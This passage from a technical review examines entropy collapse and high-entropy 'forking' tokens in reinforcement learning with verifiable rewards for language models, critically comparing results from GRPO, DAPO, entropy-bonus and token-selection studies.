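How far entropy falls depends on the number of gradient steps per batch and on the training data. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one gradient step per batch, its entropy fell from 0.37 nats to 0.12. With four steps, it fell to 0.02. It also fell to 0.02 with one step per batch when they trained on 616 similar problems instead of the full 17,000.

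Rounding error may cause some of the fall in entropy. Training software often rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing PPO's probability ratio. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this makes the ratio too large on average, so rewarded tokens reach the clipping limit too soon. When they removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose in a DAPO run where it had previously collapsed. They suggest that numerical errors like this caused some reported collapses. Clipping errors can't explain every case, though, because entropy also collapsed in Xu and colleagues' run with one step per batch, where clipping has no effect.

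### Four meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" for at least four things: low token entropy, few distinct solution strategies, groups whose responses all earn the same reward, and falling pass@k. These often occur together, but one can occur without another. The table describes four hypothetical policies that each answer a single problem in 1,000 tokens, with groups of eight responses.

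| Policy | Average entropy (nats) | Strategies | Groups with no reward variance | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of eight correct methods with its first token, then writes a fixed text | 0.002 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Always uses one correct method, with two equally likely wordings at 300 positions | 0.21 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Writes a fixed text, then gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
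| Draws every token evenly from 100 words | 4.6 | None | 100% | 0% |

The policy with eight methods has about a hundredth of the entropy of the policy with one method and flexible wording, because averaging over tokens gives very little weight to a single important choice. A group without reward variance may also be a sign of success, since a policy that always solves the problem earns the same reward for every response.

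In real runs, too, entropy can collapse without lowering pass@k. Jin and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with four steps per batch. It ended with almost no entropy, but its pass@64 on mathematics was about three points higher than before training.

### The law $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$

Cui and colleagues plotted validation accuracy $R$ against entropy $H$ and found that runs without any entropy control lay close to the curve

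$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

They fitted the curve to models from all four families, on mathematics and code, using only two coefficients, $a$ and $b$, for more than 200 data points. On Qwen2.5-7B, three algorithms that estimate advantages differently gave the same curve, so they take $a$ and $b$ to be properties of the model and the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size.

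For example, if $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, accuracy is 36% at 0.25 nats and 45% at 0.1 nats. The maximum is $b - a$, or 50% in this case, and is reached at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues infer that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and that accuracy stops rising when no entropy is left.

They also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. These errors are less impressive than they sound, because the first 36 steps were 15% of the run, and their average run had made 76% of its gain after 8%. If the Qwen2.5 runs followed this average, most of the improvement had already happened in the steps used for fitting. A forecast that kept accuracy at its last measured level would have been a useful comparison.

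The exponential form also adds very little, because at such low entropies $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$ and the curve is nearly a straight line. A run that starts at 0.25 nats and has lost 73% of its entropy should have made 75% of its total gain under the law and 73% under a straight line. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and level off together will fit about as well, whether or not one causes the other.

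### Runs that leave the curve

Jin and colleagues tested whether a policy could keep its entropy and still become more accurate. They used an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level of 0.37 nats. Entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. Only the early gains coincided with a fall in entropy.

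Cui and colleagues found that a fixed entropy bonus could keep entropy steady but did not beat their other baselines, and that a penalty for diverging from the original model kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. Their own methods, which restrict updates on a small fraction of tokens, left entropy more than ten times as high as under GRPO and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by about six points. The ceiling $b - a$ therefore applies only to the training recipe that produced the curve. Cui and colleagues limit the law to runs without intervention and acknowledge that it may not be universal, because other researchers have seen different entropy patterns.

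Accuracy can also differ when entropy does not. The two GRPO runs of Xu and colleagues had the same starting model, the same data and nearly the same entropy throughout. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the run with eight steps per batch averaged 45.5% and the run with one step averaged 50.1%. On Qwen3-4B-Base the figures were 44.8% and 50.1%. If $a$ and $b$ depended only on the model and the data, the runs should have finished level. (The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks, which flatters all the results but is unlikely to account for a gap this large.)

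### Accuracy, variety and calibration

The table gives some of Jin and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The mathematics columns are averages over five benchmarks. The last column averages scores on LiveCodeBench (coding) and IF-Eval (instruction following), although all the training was on mathematics. Clip-higher is DAPO's looser limit on raising the probability of rewarded tokens.

| Training | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Mathematics pass@64 (%) | Other pass@64 (%) |
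|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, two steps | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, four steps | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Four steps, adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Four steps, clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |

Final entropy varies thirtyfold among the trained models, but their accuracy on mathematics differs by at most 1.5 points. Pass@64 is more sensitive to entropy. Taking more steps per batch lowered entropy and reduced pass@64 by about three points, and keeping entropy up restored most of that loss.

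The pattern reverses outside mathematics, where training lowered pass@64 in every run and the runs with the highest entropy lost the most. The model trained only on non-positive advantages ended with an entropy of 0.88 nats, and its pass@64 fell to 44.3%. High entropy on mathematics problems evidently does not preserve a model's range on other tasks.

Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance. Under a law like the one above, entropy and accuracy would have a correlation of −1 on every benchmark. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, +0.63 on IF-Eval, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. Entropy's correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59. They conclude that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance. That seems right for accuracy, but entropy does carry some information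 about pass@k in the trained subject.

Entropy closely tracked variety of wording, measured as the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.88 over four training settings. But paraphrases of one method would also have a high share of distinct sequences, so this share is a poor measure of how many strategies the model uses.

The models in these runs also became overconfident. Before training, correct responses had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. This effect was stronger with a negative entropy bonus, which deepens the collapse, and weaker with a positive one. Jin and colleagues call this miscalibration, although a strict test of calibration would compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. Part of the narrowing follows directly from the low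 entropy. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is minus the entropy, so at 0.018 nats correct and wrong responses both average close to zero, which leaves hardly any room for a gap. The model is still overconfident, because it now gives its wrong answers high probability too.

### The path of entropy

Petrenko and colleagues argue that the level of entropy during training matters more than its final value. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks carried out with simulated apps. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. With the smaller model on AppWorld, algorithms that lost entropy early did significantly worse than those that kept it steady.

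They also added up the entropy over all steps before each checkpoint and found that this total correlated with test accuracy. This is weaker evidence. The total can only grow during training and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would correlate even if entropy had no effect on accuracy.

Comparing algorithms avoids this problem. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO, which uses the average of the other responses as its baseline and takes one gradient step per batch, lost considerably less. RLOO also had the best AppWorld results, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, without any explicit entropy control. However, RLOO also avoids stale samples, and the comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that this helps even when entropy collapses.

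The link between entropy and accuracy was stronger on AppWorld than on mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised the models heavily for contest problems, so training mainly sharpened solutions the models already had. If so, the harm from collapse depends on how much the model still has to discover.

### Supervised training beforehand

A policy can lose much of its entropy before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and then choose the checkpoint with the best pass@1. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, argue that this checkpoint can be the worst starting point for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two coding models for different lengths of time, then trained each checkpoint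 with GRPO for 400 steps. The table shows results for the shortest and longest fine-tuning that they followed with GRPO, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Epochs | Entropy (nats) | pass@1 before (%) | pass@10 before (%) | Peak pass@10 during GRPO (%) | pass@10 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
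| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 87.5 |

These entropy values are from the point where the answer begins, so they aren't comparable with averages over whole responses. For the Qwen model, longer fine-tuning raised pass@1 before GRPO but lowered its peak afterwards. Pass@64 before GRPO hardly varied (89.7% to 93.2%), so all the checkpoints could solve about the same problems. For the DeepSeek model, entropy fell by half without any harm.

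Their explanation starts from groups in which every response earns the same reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the expected reward variance in a group of $g$ responses is $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$. In a group of eight, all responses earn the same reward with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which exceeds one half when $p$ is below 0.083. The DeepSeek checkpoints started with solve rates at least four times this threshold. In one seed, the longest-trained Qwen checkpoint's solve rate had fallen to 2% by step 200, and at that rate 85% of groups provide no learning signal.

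That explains why the policy couldn't recover better than it explains the initial decline. By the formula, the longest-trained Qwen checkpoint should start with fewer wasted groups than the shortest-trained one, 19% compared with 27%. The missing factor may be how much the success rate varies across problems. A model with a pass@1 of 19% might solve every problem 19% of the time, or it might always solve 19% of problems and never solve the rest, in which case every group is uniform. Longer fine-tuning could well move a model towards the second case.

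The main result also depends on the evaluation. The peak figures come from 20 samples per problem during training, whereas the before and after figures use 128. With 128 samples, GRPO lowered pass@10 at all five lengths of fine-tuning on Qwen, and the gap between the shortest and longest was 4 points instead of 32. The test had only 40 problems. Entropy also predicted peak pass@10 no better than pass@1 did, with rank correlations of +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1. A long supervised stage seems to be a warning sign for a weak model, but there is little evidence that low entropy causes the harm.

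### Entropy explosion

Attempts to prevent entropy collapse can raise entropy too much. When Xu and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 to GRPO, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer and increasingly unconstrained. On AIME 2024, pass@64 was 54.9%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary GRPO. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Xu and colleagues report a higher pass@8 than pass@16 for this run, which is impossible when both come from the same samples.

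Only a narrow range of entropy coefficients limits collapse without driving entropy too high, and that range differs between set-ups. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little influence, 0.005 kept entropy steady, and 0.01 made it explode. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, 0.001 eased the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training.

Mei and colleagues showed that the best policy under an entropy bonus is a softmax of the rewards divided by the coefficient, which explains why the threshold can be so sharp. Suppose that one token at some position is good, and that 100,000 others each lower the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. With a coefficient $\tau$, the useless tokens together get $100{,}000 \times e^{-0.1/\tau}$ times the probability of the good one. This ratio is 0.0002 when $\tau$ is 0.005 and 4.5 when $\tau$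 is 0.01, so doubling the coefficient raises the useless tokens' share of the probability from 0.02% to 82%. The 10-point figure is only illustrative, and GRPO's scaling of advantages would move the threshold, but any large vocabulary creates the same problem because the bonus rewards spreading probability over useless tokens as much as over good alternatives.

The sampler mismatch that Wang and colleagues studied can make entropy explode even without an entropy bonus. Petrenko and colleagues found that DAPO's clip-higher setting could also make entropy rise uncontrollably, as it did for their 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld.

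### A limit on learning or ordinary improvement?

Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning. When a problem has a fixed right answer, a policy that always gives that answer is optimal and has zero entropy.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning improves when the reward is the negative of the response's average token entropy, with no check on the answer. Such a reward can help only if the answers the model already favours are mostly right. Petrenko and colleagues interpret such results as sharpening a well-calibrated model, which can improve pass@1 but harms pass@k.

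Entropy collapse does not always lower pass@k. The run by Xu and colleagues with one step per batch had almost no entropy left, but its pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 66.5%. Clip-higher and the two methods of Cui and colleagues, all meant to keep entropy up, reached 63.3%, 64.7% and 65.5%. These differences are small, since each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Still, the results show that raising entropy is not enough to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

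The evidence that entropy collapse limits performance comes partly from how models behave when they are uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that models tend to check and correct their own work where entropy is high, and that rare solutions also coincide with high entropy during training. Difficulty could explain this correlation, because a hard step makes a model both uncertain and more likely to check itself. Cui and colleagues go further and attribute the ceiling on performance to the loss of entropy, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. Their gains on the 32-billion-parameter model support this, but some collapsed runs also scored well, which suggests that entropy loss is at most part of the explanation.

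The most direct evidence that entropy collapse harms later learning comes from training models on two tasks in sequence. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, continued from the best checkpoint on AppWorld, then repeated the experiment in the other order. Over three seeds, models first trained with GRPO learned the second task significantly worse than those that had kept their entropy. A benchmark score taken after the first stage would not show this loss. The models were also trained with different algorithms, so something other than entropy may explain the difference. One way to test this would be to sample from the collapsed model at a higher temperature during the second stage, which would restore variety without changing the starting weights.

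## High-entropy tokens and where the learning lands

A language model's average entropy comes mostly from a few positions where the model is very uncertain about the next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each position in more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at only a fifth. If a position has just two candidate tokens, 0.01 nats means that the less likely one has a probability of about 0.001, and 0.672 nats means a split of roughly 60 to 40.

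Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because several continuations are plausible at those positions and the choice among them can change the direction of the solution. Entropy depends on the position, so "thus" can be a forking token in one sentence and not in the next. Some words have higher entropy on average, though. Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included connectives such as "wait", "however", "unless" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions.

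### Changing the temperature at forks

To test whether forks matter, the researchers used one sampling temperature for tokens with entropy above the 0.672-nat threshold (the forks) and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at forks hurt accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at forks gave far better results than raising it at the other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

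Much of this contrast would appear in any language model. Lowering the temperature at a near-certain position changes almost nothing, because one token already has nearly all the probability. Raising it does damage, because at a temperature of 2 an alternative with a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.09, and a long answer has thousands of positions where the alternative is a mistake. Lowering the temperature at forks also does harm, and this result is more informative because always taking the most likely connective might just as well have helped.

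Training largely preserves which token positions have high entropy. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps, took responses from the trained model, and computed the entropy at every position under each earlier checkpoint. The base and trained models shared 86.67% of the positions in their top 20% by entropy, compared with 20% expected by chance. Entropy rose most where it was already high and hardly changed where it was low. The rise occurred because this run used clip-higher, unlike the GRPO runs in which entropy collapsed.

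### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The main experiment changes DAPO only by restricting the gradient to tokens whose entropy is among the top 20% in the batch. The model still writes complete responses, and the advantage still comes from the final answer. The table compares this version with ordinary DAPO on the same 17,000 mathematics problems.

| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Average response length |
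|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

The 8-billion-parameter models perform equally well, but the advantage of training on forks grows with model size. The largest gain, 11 points on AIME 2025, equals about three of the contest's 30 problems. The 32B model trained on forks also did better on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, although it was trained only on math problems. In every pair, the model trained on forks wrote longer responses, so longer reasoning may explain part of its advantage.

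Training the 8B model on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results, and the model's entropy fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that forking tokens account for nearly all of the improvement from RLVR, and that the other tokens contribute little or even hinder it.

The researchers also varied the share of highest-entropy tokens used for training. The 8B model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50%. At 14B and 32B, using 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. Overall entropy was highest at 20%, which the researchers interpret as better exploration. That explanation is incomplete, because if low-entropy tokens drive entropy down, dropping more of them should keep it higher still, but entropy was lower at 10% than at 20%. The researchers suggest that a 10% share leaves out some useful forking tokens.

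### The gradient at a near-certain position

Some of this follows from the softmax alone. With an advantage of 1, drawing token $c$ changes the logits by $e_c - \pi$, whose squared length is $1 - 2\pi(c) + C$, where $C$ is the collision probability. Averaging over the possible draws gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_c - \pi\|^2 = \sum_c \pi(c)\big(1 - 2\pi(c) + C\big) = 1 - 2C + C = 1 - C.$$

The average change in the drawn token's own logit, $\mathbb{E}[1-\pi(c)]$, is also $1-C$, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, point out. Entropy sets a ceiling on this number. Because $-\log p$ is never less than $1-p$,

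$$H = \sum_c \pi(c)\big(-\log\pi(c)\big) \;\ge\; \sum_c \pi(c)\big(1-\pi(c)\big) = 1 - C.$$

| Next-token distribution | Entropy (nats) | Expected squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9987 and 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, with 32 alternatives sharing 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| X, Y and W (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
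| Four first words (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.28 | 0.70 |

A position with entropy below 0.01 nats has an expected squared gradient of at most about 0.003. If the expected squared gradient averages 0.5 over the highest-entropy fifth of positions, the total for the confident half of the tokens is less than 2% of the total for that fifth. This calculation doesn't use rewards or training data, so the imbalance would be the same if the rewards were random.

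Above the threshold, entropy is only a rough guide to gradient size. Two of the distributions in the table have the same entropy, but one has an expected squared gradient two and a half times as large as the other. Tokens below the threshold can also have non-negligible gradients. A 90/10 split has far too little entropy to be in the top fifth, but its expected squared gradient is still 0.18.

The size of the total update also depends on the gradients' directions, which squared lengths don't capture. A thousand gradients of length 0.05 that all point the same way sum to a vector of length 50, while a thousand of length 0.7 in random directions sum to one of length about 22. Small updates at confident positions could therefore matter if they point in similar directions.

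Averages also obscure how uneven the updates are at a confident position. When two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, draws of the rarer one supply 99% of the expected squared gradient. An entropy-based mask discards these rare draws along with the thousands of routine ones. Removing the rare draws might be why the mask helps, since an unlikely token in a correct response is often a harmless mistake that the update would reinforce. None of these studies tested whether this explains the gains at 14B and 32B.

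### How much a token can reveal about the outcome

He and colleagues add an argument about information. A perfect learner would look at the reward and ask which tokens now seem more likely to have been drawn. The average size of that revision is the mutual information between the next token and the reward, given the text so far, and it can never exceed the entropy of the token:

$$I(y_t;\, r \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\le\; H_t.$$

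At a 99/1 position the limit is 0.06 nats, so on average the reward can justify only a small revision there. High entropy, however, does not guarantee high mutual information. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and the choice makes no difference to what follows, the entropy is 0.69 nats but the mutual information is zero. A binary reward also carries at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so entropy above that level, which is almost equal to the 0.672-nat threshold, does not raise the limit. The bound is a reason to expect little from any one confident position, but it can't be used to rank the forks.

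It also applies to one position at a time, and small amounts add up across positions. Suppose a solution has 100 positions, each with a 1% chance of a fatal slip. The model succeeds 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Halving the chance of a slip at every position raises this to 61%, and all the improvement happens at positions with an entropy of 0.06 nats or less.

### Where the distribution changes

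Papers on RLVR often make two distinct claims together, that RLVR changes the model's output mainly at forks and that training on forks alone is enough.

There is good evidence that training changes the output mainly at high-entropy tokens, although the measurements are small. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a single-author handbook, compares Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of training on mathematics. The original model generated 64 tokens for each of 32 problems, always choosing the most likely token, and both models then scored those 2,048 tokens. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total absolute change in log-probability, the top 5% for 49.9%, and the top half for 99.8%. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and its change was 0.95. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise reports that RLVR substantially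 shifts only a small fraction of next-token distributions.

This concentration also comes partly from how log-probabilities depend on logits. If training raises a token's logit by a small amount $g$ relative to all its rivals, its log-probability rises by about $(1-p)g$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The rise is $0.5g$ for a forking token with probability 0.5 and $0.01g$ for a token with probability 0.99, a fiftyfold difference. Verma would therefore have found a strong concentration even if training had moved the logits equally everywhere. The figures measure where the output changed, which is what a user would notice, but not where the training signal acted.

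A large change does not always improve the model. The trained model in this comparison gained 2.1 points of pass@1 on 30 problems from its training task, but its AIME score in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%.

A more direct test is to swap tokens between the two models during generation. *Sparse but Critical* describes experiments that insert the trained model's tokens into the base model's text, and the reverse. Such swaps can show whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, but not whether training could have skipped all the others. Updates at confident positions also change the shared weights, which may help produce the right change at a fork.

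### Is a fifth of the tokens special?

At 8B, the case for training only on high-entropy tokens is that it matches training on all tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, found that training on a random 20% of tokens comes close too. Using DAPO on the same Qwen3-8B base model, they reached 42.6% accuracy this way, compared with 43.6% for all tokens. They describe this as recovering 97.8% of the full score, but that figure includes any accuracy the model had before training.

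A random subset of tokens works because its gradient points in the same direction as the full gradient on average, but with more noise. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so a few hundred of them may estimate the update nearly as well as a few thousand. A random fifth of the tokens contains only a fifth of the high-entropy forks, or 4% of all tokens.

In a separate set of runs with different data, Li and colleagues included a model trained only on high-entropy tokens.

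| Tokens used | AIME (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Minerva (%) | MATH (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 34.2 | 25.7 | 71.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 32.8 | 22.9 | 70.9 | 33.7 |
| High entropy only | 1.8 | 33.7 | 27.5 | 74.4 | 34.4 |

The average matches the tie that Wang and colleagues found, but the results on individual benchmarks differ. Here, training on forks helped on MATH and hurt on AIME, whereas their largest gains at 14B and 32B were on AIME. This disagreement may be noise, since an AIME score of 5.8% is less than two problems out of 30.

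Random selection cannot account for the gains over all tokens at 14B and 32B, sizes at which Li and colleagues made no such comparison. It also doesn't explain why training on the bottom 80% of tokens by entropy did so badly in the study by Wang and colleagues, although that set had four times as many tokens as a random fifth. Forks may well be necessary but highly redundant, so that training suffers little when most of them are dropped at random but badly when all of them are.

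### What low-entropy tokens can teach

Even that may overstate the importance of high-entropy tokens. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the bottom-80% experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averaged 13.0% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. DAPO on all tokens raised the average to 41.1%. Training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy raised it to 35.8%, or 81% of the full gain. Training on the lowest-entropy 90% achieved 94% of the full gain, and training on the highest-entropy 20% achieved 96%.

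Some of the improvement these models share may be easy to learn. The starting model scored only 23.4% on MATH-500, and a model can improve a lot just by learning to finish its answers and state them in the expected form. Low-entropy tokens might be enough for that while contributing little to harder reasoning.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They divided tokens by the sign of the advantage and by whether their entropy was above or below the group's average, then trained a separate model on each of the four kinds. The model trained on low-entropy tokens from correct responses improved early and then stalled. It needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the AIME accuracy of the model trained on high-entropy tokens from correct responses. Its entropy collapsed, as expected from the four cases of entropy change, and its pass@256 ended below that of the untrained model.

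Training on low-entropy tokens from wrong responses worked better, keeping entropy up and improving both accuracy and pass@32. Training on high-entropy tokens from wrong responses, however, converged about 1.5 times as fast and reached a higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues had already found that excluding high-probability tokens lowered performance on logic puzzles. The claim that low-entropy tokens contribute almost nothing therefore looks too strong, at least for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

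### Selecting by gradient size

If forks matter because their gradients are large, one could select tokens by gradient size directly. GMTS, short for gradient magnitude-based token selection, does roughly this. The gradient of a token's objective is a coefficient $\omega_t$ times the gradient of its log-probability. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, $\omega_t$ is the probability ratio times the advantage, or zero if clipping has removed the token. Lv and colleagues use entropy as a stand-in for the other factor and rank tokens by

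$$\delta_t = |H_t\,\omega_t|.$$

GMTS differs from selection by entropy mainly because it also uses the advantage. In a group of eight responses with one correct, the advantage is +2.65 for the correct response and −0.38 for each wrong one. A token in the correct response therefore outranks a token in a wrong response unless the latter has at least seven times its entropy. As a result, GMTS selects most of its tokens from responses with whichever outcome was rarer in the group.

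To justify using entropy in place of gradient length, Lv and colleagues prove that the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1 as the drawn token's probability approaches 1. In practice, the two quantities are still far from this limit. At a probability of 0.99 with one alternative, the gradient has a length of 0.014 and the entropy is 0.056, four times as large. The proof also leaves out draws of the rare alternative at the same position, which give a gradient about 100 times as long. Software that computes the entropy already has the probabilities needed to compute the exact gradient length at the logits, $\sqrt{1-2p+C}$. Ranking tokens by this length would have included the rare draws, and a comparison with the entropy ranking would have been useful.

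The experiments double as a fresh test of selection by entropy. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Algorithm | All tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) | Top 20% by GMTS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 41.1 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 38.8 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 49.5 | 46.4 | 49.8 |

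Lv and colleagues ran eight more comparisons on code and commonsense questions. Across all twelve comparisons, selecting tokens by entropy did better than using all tokens in six and worse in six. GMTS did better than using all tokens in all twelve, by 1.1 points on average. Each result comes from a single seed, and many of the differences are under a point, but twelve wins out of twelve are hard to attribute to chance alone.

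They also found that, on the 1.5B model, keeping the 50% of tokens with the highest entropy worked better than keeping the top 20%, by 1.0 points with DAPO and 1.3 points with GRPO.

These runs do not closely reproduce the original study's conditions. For the mathematics models in the table, Lv and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens instead of 20,480, used a learning rate 30 times as high, and took one gradient step per batch instead of sixteen. With one step, clipping has no effect, so the gain from GMTS there can only come from its use of the advantage. They also report 56.1% for GMTS on Qwen3-8B, compared with 54.2% for selection by entropy. The second figure comes from Wang and colleagues, whose runs allowed responses five times as long, so the two are not strictly comparable.

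### Beyond Qwen

The training experiments described so far in this section all used Qwen models, but Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B. The base model solved about 1% of the training problems and often got stuck repeating words, so they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. During reinforcement learning, training on forks again beat training on all tokens. Both versions scored poorly on AIME 2024, and the researchers call the result less convincing than those on Qwen.

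The fine-tuning makes the Llama experiment an even weaker test of generality, because a Llama model that has learned to reason from Qwen's solutions has probably picked up some of Qwen's connectives, including some of its forking tokens. A more independent test would start from a model whose developers had trained it on other reasoning data, and would include training on a random 20% of tokens as a control.

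### Other ways of finding the decisive tokens

Token entropy is one of several measures that could identify which tokens matter most for learning. Li and colleagues prefer attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text when it produces a token. The two measures were only weakly correlated (−0.19). Training on the 20% of tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable but reached only 31.7%, compared with 34.4% for all tokens. Training on the 20% with the most diffuse attention collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three runs averaged 35.8%, but that figure is inflated because it excludes the runs that collapsed.

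A single token may also be too small a unit. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) looked for good places to branch a partly written solution into several continuations. They found that high-entropy tokens cluster in short stretches of text, so branching at the most uncertain tokens keeps resampling the same few phrases. The table gives the chance of finding at least one correct solution within a fixed budget.

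| Where the search branches | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| At random positions | 10.0 |
| At the highest-entropy tokens | 12.0 |
| At evenly spaced positions | 13.3 |
| At the start of the highest-entropy sentences | 17.3 |

Branching at high-entropy tokens produced the most varied text immediately after the branch, but it solved fewer problems than branching at regular intervals. This result comes from search rather than training, but it suggests that several neighbouring high-entropy tokens can belong to one decision, and that counting each as a separate fork overstates the number of decisions in a solution.

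In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) report that the most common branch points for three models on AIME problems were variables, digits and operators such as $=$, $+$ and $-$, rather than words like "wait" or "suppose". On the 2024 problems, 83% of branch points fell inside a key step of the solution or just after one. This is weak evidence about forks, even though the choice of a sign can decide whether an answer is right, because their rule as printed favours positions where the model is nearly certain. It picks the position where the ten most likely tokens have the lowest average log-probability. That average is −2.3 when the ten tokens are equally likely, but −6.2 when one has probability 0.991 and the other nine have 0.001 each. Wang and colleagues also found parts of mathematical expressions among the lowest-entropy tokens, so the two lists are compatible.

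In one of their own checks, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, majority-vote accuracy was 86.0% whether they branched where that average was lowest, where it was highest, or where entropy was highest.

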